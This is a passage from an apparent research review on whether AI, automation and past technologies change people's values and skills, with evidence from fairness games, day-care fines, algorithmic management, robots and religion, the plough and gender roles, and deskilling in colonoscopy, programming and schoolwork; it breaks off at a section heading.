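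The follow-up, Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), makes it harder to see the training as strategic at all. Across three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals made by themselves or by others. If the AI learned to accept $2 out of $10, the proposer could keep $8, but if it learned to accept no less than $4, the proposer could keep only $6. Accepting low offers was therefore profitable both during training and later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, which suggests that they were following an intuition about fairness rather than calculating what would benefit them.

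The translator shortened her sentences because the agency paid her to, and the participants in Goergen and colleagues' studies tried to please an assessor. The people training an AI in the 2024 study instead gave up money to reject unfair offers, which they probably already approved of doing. When the training ended, they lost one reason to reject such offers, but they lost no payment and still had their ordinary reasons for disliking them. Their behaviour may have lasted because it agreed with their values, so the result does not show that people will also keep behaviour they adopted only for money.

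The effect may also be uncommon outside the laboratory. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let participants choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read an explanation of how. Most agreed to the training, and most skipped the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read the explanation, some of the readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with. Most people whose work trains AI have little opportunity to react this way. Many translators, for example, didn't know that their published texts would train machine translation, so they can't have translated differently because of it.

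### The fine that parents got used to

The best-known evidence that behaviour can outlast an incentive comes from outside AI research. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of ten shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. A babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was fairly cheap for childcare. At the start of week 17, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

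| Weeks | Late arrivals per week, average centre with the fine | Late arrivals per week, average centre without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, fine cancelled | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled and stayed at that level. Bowles's account of rewards displacing inner motives fits the increase. In this account, parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt they were paying for a service. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) call this explanation "intuitively powerful". It does not explain the last four weeks as well, when the service was free again and the guilt might have been expected to return. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another social norm to explain those weeks, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

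"A Fine Is a Price" also gives an explanation in which parents are perfectly selfish and their preferences never change. The day-care contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not know what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose that some owners are severe and would expel a child, while others are mild and can only impose a fine. Parents who don't know which kind of owner they have are careful. An owner who announces a fine of ten shekels reveals that she is mild, and parents for whom an extra half-hour is worth more than ten shekels start arriving late. Cancelling the fine doesn't make them careful again, because they still know that the worst she can do is impose a small charge.

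A third explanation is that the fine made lateness so common that it could continue without the fine. A teacher already waiting for five children loses very little by waiting for a sixth, so a parent has less reason to hurry when many others are late. Bowles's model of conformity works in much the same way.

Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data whether the fine changed what parents knew or changed the norm. They followed the parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, although parents had responded to its introduction within that time. Following families who moved to another day-care centre could help separate the explanations. Parents who had learned only that their previous owner was lenient would have to be careful again with a new one, but parents who had come to see a teacher's time as something to buy would keep that attitude, which would be a change in preference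 in Bowles's sense.

The same problem would arise with an AI system. If an agency's software deducted ten yuan for every late translation, translators would learn that lateness cost ten yuan and that nobody called to complain. They might keep delivering late after the agency switched the software off, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a lasting loss of conscientiousness.

### Work managed by software

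Drivers, couriers and freelancers often get their jobs, ratings and pay through software whose rules they can't see. Eliane Bucher and colleagues (2021) studied how gig workers adjust their behaviour to avoid penalties this software might impose, which they called anticipatory compliance. Goergen and colleagues mention similar reports of people trying to "pacify" an assessor, taking classes on getting past AI hiring filters, and editing their applications to "beat the bots".

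Workers who can't see a rule respond to what they guess it is. Suppose a freelancer thinks there is a 10% chance that refusing a job will cost her 1,000 yuan of future work. She will accept a bad job as long as it leaves her less than 100 yuan worse off, even if the platform has no such rule. If the platform did have the rule and quietly dropped it, she would behave the same way, because she would see no change. Her compliance could therefore outlast the incentive for years without any change in her preferences. The parents in Haifa, by contrast, could learn from a notice on the board that the fine was over. A fair test of persistence has to make sure that workers are told the system is gone and believe it.

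The recent field evidence from Goergen and colleagues is more about getting work than doing it. Besides the Upwork pilot, they surveyed 1,421 people who had just taken a game-based hiring test from the software company Equalture. The company had not said who or what would assess them, but most suspected an algorithm. Those who suspected it more strongly said they had adjusted their behaviour more. But the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for less than 2% of the differences in how much people said they adjusted. The correlation may also arise because people who generally try to please assessors think harder about who the assessor might be.

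Many employers let software do the first round of screening and tell applicants that a human makes the final decision. In another of Goergen and colleagues' experiments, applicants in this situation presented themselves as more analytical than they did to a human alone, but less analytical than they did to an AI alone. Workers may similarly keep adapting to software after their employer has put a manager in charge of it.

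A change in how workers treat each other would matter more than a change in how they describe themselves. Armin Granulo and colleagues (2024) found that people were less willing to help their colleagues when algorithms managed them. Strategic adaptation can explain this if the software counts deliveries but not favours. A courier who spends fifteen minutes showing a newcomer around makes one fewer delivery and gets no credit for helping. If that is the reason, couriers should become helpful again as soon as a human dispatcher takes over and notices who helps.

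Couriers who have spent years under a system that never rewarded helping might not start helping each other as soon as it is removed, because they might have stopped noticing when a colleague needs help. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's players similarly thought less about fairness even after their incentive had gone.

Neither Bucher and colleagues nor Granulo and colleagues followed the same workers into a job without the software. Couriers who most dislike being scored would probably leave a platform first, so comparing those who left with those who stayed would not be enough. A better test would be for a platform to switch off the scoring in randomly chosen cities, announce the change, and record for a year how often couriers helped each other. If helping recovered within days, the couriers had only been adapting to the score. A recovery over several months would point to habits or to a norm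 that took time to rebuild. If helping increased only as new couriers replaced the old ones, the software had probably changed the people who worked under it.

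## What earlier technologies and jobs did to people's values

Most experiments on how people adapt to AI have lasted days or weeks. By contrast, farmers have used ploughs for thousands of years, factories have used robots for decades, and researchers have followed some American workers from the 1960s to the 1990s. If work and technology change values, evidence from these cases should show it. Hardly any of that evidence comes from experiments, though. Farmers chose to plough and workers choose their jobs, so researchers have to work out whether a technology or job changed people's values or people who already held those values were more likely to choose it.

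### Automation and religion

The evidence closest to AI is about religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies that follow places or people over time, and one experiment. The importance people give to religion is close to the value Schwartz calls tradition. One of the studies instead measures belief in God, which is not a value.

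The first study covers 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. Gallup had asked more than two million people whether religion was an important part of their daily life, and Jackson and colleagues compared the share who said yes with the number of industrial robots in each country. That share fell by about 3% a decade where robots were common (one standard deviation above the average) and hardly changed where they were rare. The result held after the researchers allowed for income per person, population, mobile phones, access to electricity and acceptance of things like divorce and abortion, although only 49 countries had data on the last of these. It also held when they excluded Muslim-majority countries, which had few robots and little religious decline.

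They found much the same inside the United States, using answers from over a million people in 110 metropolitan areas between 2008 and 2016. The number of robots grew by 1.75% in Shreveport, Louisiana, between 2010 and 2015, and by 33.5% in Charleston, West Virginia. Religion again declined by about 3% a decade in areas where robots had spread quickly, and did not change significantly where they had spread slowly. Income, unemployment, population and the number of residents who had not moved did not explain the difference. This is a stricter test because American cities have more in common than countries do.

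But these places may have become less religious for other reasons. Robots spread in the same years as smartphones and social media, and a count of mobile phone subscriptions doesn't distinguish smartphones from basic phones. An effect across a whole city is also odd, since most residents never work near an industrial robot.

The third study therefore followed individuals. It used a New Zealand survey in which 69,021 people took part at least once between 2009 and 2020, and 46,680 of them reported their religion more than once. The survey had no questions about AI, so the researchers used the importance of computer programming in each person's occupation as a stand-in. People whose jobs scored one standard deviation above the average had 45% lower odds of believing in God. For example, if 50% of people in average jobs believe, about 35% of people in those higher-scoring jobs do. The gap remained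 after the researchers controlled for age, gender, politics, social position and the importance of other sciences in the job. But it may exist only because people who become programmers were less religious to begin with.

Jackson and colleagues compared each person's answers over time for 5,542 people who had completed at least six surveys. People were less likely to believe in God when their job involved more programming than usual. This association was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) but only about a quarter as strong as the association found by comparing different people, so most of the gap in belief between people probably comes from who goes into programming.

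When the New Zealand researchers included people's earlier jobs in the model, the job held two surveys before predicted disbelief, while the current job no longer clearly did. They suggest that a person could lose their faith while working in such a job and not regain it after leaving. That is possible, but most people's jobs are so similar from one survey to the next that it is hard to determine with any model which job mattered.

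The fourth study was about AI itself. It surveyed 238 employees, most of them Muslim, at an Indonesian food manufacturer that was introducing AI. Those who had used AI more gave less religious answers a week later (a correlation of −0.24), even after the researchers allowed for how religious they had been at the start. However, the two surveys used different questions about religion, so the study could not measure how much less religious anyone had become. A week is also a very short time for people's religious beliefs to change.

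Only the experiment assigned people at random. Half of its 1,371 participants read about three advances in AI, such as ChatGPT, and the other half read about three topics in other sciences, such as photosynthesis. They then rated how far the reading had strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. The AI group's ratings were 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale, and 1.05 points lower among religious participants. The reading clearly caused the difference, but no group read a neutral text, so reading about other sciences may have brought believers closer to God while reading about AI had no effect.

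Jackson and colleagues think automation makes religion less useful. People have long prayed or consulted shamans about the weather, illness and money, and they may do so less if a machine seems able to solve these problems. In the experiment, participants associated AI less with the laws of nature than they did other science, and this statistically accounted for the whole difference in conviction. The explanation fits ChatGPT much better than a robot that welds car doors, but the studies of countries and cities counted welding robots. The researchers expect a weaker effect where automation resembles an assembly line. They also note that Marx, Weber, Durkheim and Freud all expected industrial technology to cause a widespread loss of religion, and that it didn't.

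### Does the job change the worker?

As with the programmers, if people in demanding jobs think more independently, the job may have made them so, or employers may have picked independent thinkers. Melvin Kohn, whose surveys linked freedom at work to how much parents value independence, spent much of his career on this question. Kohn and Schooler (1978), in *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility*, analysed interviews with the same American men in 1964 and 1974 to see how the complexity of a man's work was related to his intellectual flexibility. Complexity meant how much thought and judgement the work required, and flexibility meant roughly how readily he could think a problem through from more than one side.

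To separate real change from measurement error, they measured each man's flexibility in several ways at each interview. They treated what the measures had in common as his real flexibility, and the rest as error. With the error removed, flexibility was very stable over the ten years, and the complexity of the men's work was fairly stable too.

They then estimated the effects in both directions. Let *F* be flexibility and *C* the complexity of the work. A simplified version of their model is

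*F*₁₉₇₄ = *a* × *F*₁₉₆₄ + *b* × *C*₁₉₇₄

*C*₁₉₇₄ = *c* × *C*₁₉₆₄ + *d* × *F*₁₉₆₄

If employers selected flexible men but the work didn't change how flexible they were, *d* would be positive and *b* would be zero. Two men of average flexibility in 1964 might have moved to different work by 1974, one to work one standard deviation more complex than average and the other to work one standard deviation less complex. They would still be equally flexible if *b* were zero. With invented values of *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, their flexibility would differ by 0.4 standard deviations.

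Kohn and Schooler found that the complexity of men's work and the flexibility of their thinking affected each other. The complexity of a man's current work affected his flexibility about a quarter as much as his earlier flexibility did. Flexibility had a larger but slower effect on work, as flexible men gradually moved into more complex jobs. The main doubt is about events the researchers did not measure. An illness, for example, could push a man into simpler work and also make his thinking less flexible, and the model would wrongly count the second change as an effect of the job.

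Schooler, Mulatu and Oates (1999), in *The continuing effects of substantively complex work on the intellectual functioning*, followed men and women for another twenty years and found that their work and their intellectual flexibility still influenced each other. Intellectual flexibility is closer to a skill than to a value, but Fujihara, Kikkawa and Schooler (2018), in *Work made us what we are*, also studied self-directed orientation, a readiness to act on one's own judgement instead of deferring to authority. This is close to Schwartz's value of self-direction. Among older men in both the United States and Japan, having more say over their work and being more self-directed reinforced each other.

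These studies are consistent with the surveys that found adults change little, but they suggest a different reason. Most people stay in similar work for decades. If a job keeps influencing a person's values in the same way, those values will seem stable partly because the job hasn't changed. Surveys from a period when jobs changed slowly therefore don't show how stable people's values would be if AI changed many jobs at once.

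The direction of the change would depend on how AI changes the work. Suppose our translator now approves routine drafts in an order the software sets. Her work becomes less complex, and she might slowly become less flexible and less inclined to trust her own judgement. If the software instead translates the routine texts and leaves her the contracts and poems, her work becomes more complex, and the same theory predicts the opposite effect.

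### The plough and women's work

American workers kept their jobs for years, so Kohn and Schooler could not see whether a value outlasts the work that produced it. The history of the plough covers a much longer period. In 1970, the economist Ester Boserup argued that the plough had shaped ideas about what women should do. Hoes and digging sticks don't require great strength, and women could use them while minding small children. A plough requires a strong upper body, either to pull it or to control the animal that does, and is dangerous near children. In societies that used ploughs, men therefore tended to work in the fields and women at home. By Boserup's account, people came to believe that the home was women's natural place, and kept believing it after most of them had left farming.

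In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested whether a history of plough farming affects women's roles today. They combined records of how 1,265 ethnic groups traditionally farmed with a map of where each language is now spoken to calculate the share of each country's population whose ancestors had used the plough. In 2000, about half of the women in an average country were in the labour force. Among countries with similar income, climate, soil, farm animals and early political development, the figure was 12.4 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where nobody's had. Women in countries with more plough ancestry also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament.

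Societies that already preferred to keep women at home might have adopted the plough sooner. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that ploughs help much more with wheat, barley and rye, which need a lot of land prepared in a short time, than with sorghum and millet. Soil and climate determine which of these crops will grow, and neither depends on attitudes to women. When the researchers estimated plough use from the land alone, the gap in women's employment rose to 21.6 points.

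This method works only if the land's sole effect on women's employment today is through the plough. The study tests this assumption by checking whether the two groups of crops imply the same effect of the plough. For women's employment, they do not. More women work in countries whose people came from good sorghum and millet land, even though such land had no clear connection with whether people ploughed. Something else about those places must matter, so the figure of 21.6 is not reliable. The study found no such problem for women's ownership of firms or for the seats they hold in parliament.

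The most persuasive evidence comes from Alesina and colleagues' study of women in the United States whose parents were immigrants. These women live under American laws and look for work in American labour markets. Yet among women of the same age and education in the same state, those whose parents came from countries with a tradition of ploughing were 4.3 to 6.2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than those whose parents came from countries without one. Among married women, the husband's ancestry also made a difference.

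In Europe, the researchers measured an attitude as well as behaviour. Children of immigrants from ploughing countries were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Differences in prices or opportunities can't easily explain this, since these children live in the same countries as the people they disagree with.

The difference among immigrants' daughters is 35% to 50% of the difference between countries (4.3/12.4 and 6.2/12.4). Alesina and colleagues treat this as the share of the plough's effect that comes from beliefs passed down in families. The rest would come from laws, industries and other things that people leave behind when they move. The estimate is rough, because emigrants are not typical of their countries and many settle near others from the same place, so neighbours as well as parents may be passing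 on the norm. Countries that used the plough also differ from others in religion. Allowing for that reduces the difference between countries from 12.4 to 9.9 points, although Boserup thought the plough had influenced religion too.

If the interpretation is right, a technology can affect what people value long after they have stopped using it, as models in which parents pass on their traits would predict. But the norm was not permanent. Although Europeans ploughed for thousands of years, European women have moved into paid work in large numbers since the mid-twentieth century.

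### Markets and fairness to strangers

Bowles expected markets to weaken norms such as trust. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports a different result from anthropologists and economists who ran the same games with 2,148 people in 15 populations. These populations ranged from the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who bought none of their food, to wage workers in Accra and Missouri, who bought all of theirs.

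The players divided a sum equal to a day's local wage in the ultimatum game or in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse the split. In a third game, another person could give up some of their own money to punish whoever had made the split. People were more generous in communities that bought more of their food. Where households bought 20 percentage points more of their calories, players gave away 3.4 percentage points more of the money in the dictator game and about 2 points more in the other two games. At that rate, dictator game offers would be about 17 points higher in a community that bought all its food than in one that bought none. That is most of the range in average offers, which ran from 26% to 47%.

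In the dictator game, nobody can punish the player who divides the money, so fear of punishment doesn't explain the generosity. Henrich argues that trade among strangers works better where people expect fair treatment, and that fairness and markets therefore developed together. If so, the data can't show how much of the fairness came from markets. The researchers visited each community at one point in time, and communities that already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to trade. Two populations in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Sursurunga, also made fairly high offers although they bought little of their food, so people can evidently become generous to strangers without much of a market.

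The games also may not measure a value. They involve cash and an anonymous partner, as markets typically do, so someone who trades every day may have learned how to behave in that situation without caring more about fairness in general. Henrich's team would partly agree, since they think the games bring out local norms for dealing with strangers.

The study is still relevant to AI because living with an institution can affect people differently from hearing it mentioned. Players in Elizabeth Hoffman's experiments offered less when the game resembled a market, but across societies, people with more experience of exchange offered more. So if people became less generous in an experiment after an hour with an AI system, that would not show that a society that used AI for generations would be less generous.

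### Robots and the meaning of work

In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) used surveys of workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries from 2010, 2015 and 2021. They measured robotisation by how many robots an industry had added per 10,000 workers over the previous four years. When robotisation doubled, workers found their work 0.9% less meaningful and had 1% less autonomy (control over the order, method and speed of their tasks).

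These effects are small. On the researchers' scale, 0.9% is less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. If the food industry, with 74 robots per 10,000 workers, caught up with the car industry, which has 629, their model implies that meaningfulness would fall by less than 3%. The model measures robotisation on a nearly logarithmic scale, so this increase counts as about three doublings, at 0.9% each. The researchers argue that the effects add up and calculate a fall of 6.8%, but they get this figure by multiplying the effect of one doubling by 7.5.

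An industry might buy robots because its jobs are already changing for other reasons. Nikolova and colleagues therefore estimated each industry's robotisation from how fast the same industry was adopting robots in other countries, because a local problem in Spanish car factories, for example, would not affect adoption elsewhere. This method doesn't account for workers moving between industries. Each survey interviewed different people, so if those who cared most about meaningful work had left an industry, its average answers would have changed even if no individual's values had.

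These are averages, and the effects differed greatly between workers. Nikolova and colleagues describe a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists gained time to advise patients and found their work more interesting. Their assistants, who had known where every medicine belonged, now loaded packets into the machine, following its instructions. The technicians gained status because the robot often broke down and only they were allowed to fix it. In the European surveys, too, the loss of autonomy mainly affected workers with repetitive tasks, and working with computers offset it completely.

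None of this shows that workers' values changed. The survey measured how meaningful people found their jobs, not how much they cared about having a meaningful job. An assistant who used to enjoy her work and now finds it pointless may still want the same things from it, and her complaint suggests that she does. If her values had adapted to the robot, she might have stopped minding, and this kind of survey could have recorded an improvement.

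### Does a changed vote show changed values?

People who were more exposed to robot adoption also gave more support to the radical right, according to a study of voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*). To measure exposure, the researchers estimated which jobs each person would probably have had in the labour market before automation. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was adopting robots. They did not rely on people's current jobs because someone who had lost a factory job to a robot and now drove a taxi would seem unaffected.

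A vote depends on what a person wants, what they believe and which parties are standing, and robots could affect any of these. A welder who has always wanted a secure job might switch parties because their old party no longer seems able to protect it. That would be a change in circumstances and beliefs. It would be a change in values if the welder had come to care more about national tradition and less about equality, and would vote accordingly even with a secure job.

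The evidence mostly points to circumstances and beliefs. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, found that exposed people felt worse off, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. These are all judgements about how things are going. In the 2021 study, the result also held after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and cultural traditionalism, so a shift in those attitudes can't explain all of the change in voting.

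Voters' choice of party may also have depended more on the options available than on their values. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Piero Stanig suggests that the decline of trade unions helps to explain why distress over automation benefited the right. If so, workers who wanted the same things might have turned to the left when unions were stronger.

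However, Anelli and colleagues also found that automation and these attitudes interacted, so economic trouble may have made existing attitudes matter more without creating new ones. A few survey questions measure traditionalism only roughly, so controlling for the answers doesn't completely remove its influence. The best evidence would come from workers who recovered. Italo Colantone told Bocconi University that companies that adopt robots are successful, so they produce money that governments could redistribute. If some regions compensated displaced workers generously, researchers could see how those workers voted afterwards. If they returned to their old parties, their interests had probably driven their votes. If they kept their new party and harsher views of immigrants after years of secure work, that would suggest their values had changed.

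### Which comparisons to trust

The table ranks the designs by how well they support the claim that a technology or job caused a change, with the strongest first.

| Design | Why it supports a causal claim | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues' reading experiment | Chance decided who read about AI | It had no neutral text and no later test |
| Kohn and Schooler's two interviews with the same men | It estimates selection into jobs as well as the effect of jobs | An unmeasured event could change both the job and the man |
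| New Zealanders compared with themselves | Fixed differences between people can't explain the result | Doubt may come before the change of job |
| Children of immigrants from ploughing countries | They share laws and labour markets with the comparison group | Their families differ in more than ploughs |
| Robots and work, robots and voting | Robot adoption in other countries stands in for local adoption | Workers choose their industries, and nobody followed the same people |
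| Countries and cities with more robots | It compares changes over time | Other changes happened in the same places |
| Market trade in 15 populations | The pattern covers very different societies | It is a snapshot, so fairness may have come first |

Second and third place are close. Kohn and Schooler dealt with selection more explicitly, but comparing each person with themselves removes every lasting difference between people, including those nobody thought to measure.

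Ranking the studies by how long the effects lasted would give a quite different order. The plough study would be first, and the reading experiment would be last because it measured people's answers within minutes. No design does well on both rankings. Few of the studies measured values. The strongest evidence that something like a value changed concerns self-direction at work and beliefs about women's employment. The evidence on job meaning and voting is compatible with no change in values.

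Several features of AI make these comparisons more relevant. Kohn and Schooler's results apply fairly directly, because AI tends to change how complex a person's work is, for better or worse. Jackson and colleagues' mechanism is more plausible for chatbots than for the robots they counted, because chatbots can do what people once asked of priests and experts, such as explain an illness. AI also spreads through many occupations at once. A welder who dislikes how robots have changed the factory can look for work without them, but a translator might find AI in every job she is qualified for.

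Other features weaken the comparisons. The plough stayed much the same for centuries, so each generation grew up with the same division of work and could come to regard it as natural. AI systems change within months, so a norm about what people should leave to them may be out of date before people can teach it to their children. The plough also divided work between men and women, two groups that most families contain and children easily recognise. AI may instead divide people by task, as the pharmacy robot did, and it is harder to build a lasting norm around the difference between a pharmacist and a technician.

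AI also affects different people than earlier automation did. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* points out that research on automation and politics has centred on workers with low or medium skills, and has treated the highly educated as winners who support technological progress and mainstream parties. AI is most common in technology, finance and professional services, so there is little precedent for how its heaviest users would react to losing from it. They may also have more control over AI than a factory worker has over a robot. The European surveys suggest that this control matters a great deal, and that a translator who decides when to use AI would fare better than one whose agency decides for her.

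## Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

A translator who does badly on a test without AI may have lost a skill or never acquired it. She may also have lost it while gaining another, such as finding errors in machine drafts, which a test of unaided translation would not measure. Most experiments on AI and skill study people who are learning something new, so they do not show whether experts lose skills they already have.

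### When reliance feeds on itself

A person's skill next quarter is roughly what they retain plus what practice adds. Let *S* be skill on a scale from 0 to 100, *r* the share of it that a person retains from one quarter to the next, *g* the points they would gain by doing all their work unaided, and *u* the share they actually do unaided. Then

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *r* × *S*ₜ + *g* × *u*

Let *r* be 0.9 and *g* be 10 (the numbers are invented). Someone who does all their work unaided settles at a skill of 100, because they then forget 10 points each quarter and gain 10. If they start doing only half of it unaided, their skill declines toward 50 and levels off there.

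The decline in skill may not stop if people rely on AI more as their skill falls. Suppose a translator does 50% of her work unaided when her skill is 60, and that this share rises or falls by two percentage points with each point of skill, within the limits of 0% and 100%. The table compares two translators who follow this rule with one who always does 70% of her work unaided.

| Quarter | Starts at 80, follows the rule | Starts at 60, follows the rule | Starts at 60, always does 70% unaided |
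|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 81 | 59 | 61 |
| 5 | 86 | 54 | 64 |
| 10 | 92 | 44 | 67 |

The two who follow the rule start 20 points apart and end 48 points apart. The dividing line is a skill of 70. Let *k* be the change in *u* for each point of skill, here 0.02. A translator who is one point below the line is still 0.9 points below it a quarter later, and she has lost another 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 points by practising less. She is now 1.1 points below, and the gap keeps growing. Reliance feeds on itself when

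*r* + *g* × *k* > 1

The translator with a fixed share has a *k* of zero, so her skill approaches 70 wherever she starts. A better machine can also cause skill to decline. If the machine improved enough that the other two did half their work unaided at a skill of 66 instead of 60, the dividing line would rise to 82, and the translator who starts at 80 would begin to lose skill too.

So far the model assumes that people learn nothing from work they do with AI. If someone who did all their work that way would gain *h* points a quarter, the equation becomes

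*S*ₜ₊₁ = *r* × *S*ₜ + *g* × *u* + *h* × (1 − *u*)

With *h* = 6, the translator who starts at 60 rises to 62 in the first quarter instead of falling to 59. If *h* were larger than *g*, she would learn more with AI than alone. Experiments that let some people work with AI and then test everyone without it in effect compare *h* with *g*.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.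 The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower afterward.

But the use of AI was not the only difference between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres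 where they had been highest at the start, as would happen if those early rates were high partly by luck.

Another reason for doubt is that on days when the AI was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looks good in randomised trials partly because doctors in those trials have become worse without it. A simpler explanation is that fewer patients in the second period had adenomas.

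The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

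| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before, but the margin of error for the experienced group is wide enough to allow a fall to about 23%. The less experienced endoscopists had an average of about a year and a half between their first and last phases. They were still learning during that time, and this ordinary progress could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

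Both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Someone who looks less carefully because a machine usually helps may recover much faster than someone who has forgotten what an adenoma looks like. The two studies also counted different things. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed in Poland, so the endoscopists there may have missed mostly small growths, some of which the Norwegian measure would have ignored.

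Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study, so there is little evidence that doctors in general lose skills when they use AI.

### Accountants and pilots

In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described what happened when a company stopped using software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. How much knowledge the accountants had lost became clear only after the software was gone, and they had to find ways to recover. The case shows that a loss of skill can stay hidden as long as the tool works. But the study covers only one company, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, so it can't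 show how much skill each of them lost.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. If translation is similar, our translator might keep her fluency for years while becoming worse at noticing when a sentence makes no sense in context.

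### Learning a new tool with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tests how AI affects people learning a new skill, not whether they lose existing ones. The experiment recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, though the paper's difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

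The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. Finding errors is the skill people most need if their job becomes checking what AI writes.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI users. Four people had the AI write everything, finished fastest, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so more curious or able programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

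The study also tested learning under some pressure. The researchers paid a flat $150 and told everyone to work as fast as they could, so nobody had much reason to study the library. Many jobs have similar conditions, though. In two earlier pilots, between a quarter and about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

### Better practice and worse exams

Students' performance with AI can be a misleading guide to their skill in mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI. On a later exam without AI, they did 17% worse, equivalent to scoring about 50 instead of 60.

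Another group used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. These students did 127% better on the practice problems, but their exam results did not differ detectably from those of students who had never had AI. The hints seem to have prevented the harm. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have overestimated how much both groups were learning.

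Fan reports two longer-term results. In a trial by André Barcaui with 120 students, those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform and found that after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their later results fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. Other things changed in those years, but the rise in unsupervised results is hard to explain unless students used AI to cheat.

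Newcomers may account for much of the change. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), an observational study of competitive programmers, found a shift towards a style of practice that resembles working with AI. The shift came from newer cohorts practising differently rather than from established competitors adopting AI. If that is typical, a profession could keep its current experts but produce fewer new ones. This could happen even without the effect described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where students don't train at all because they expect AI to take the job.

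### Giving up sooner

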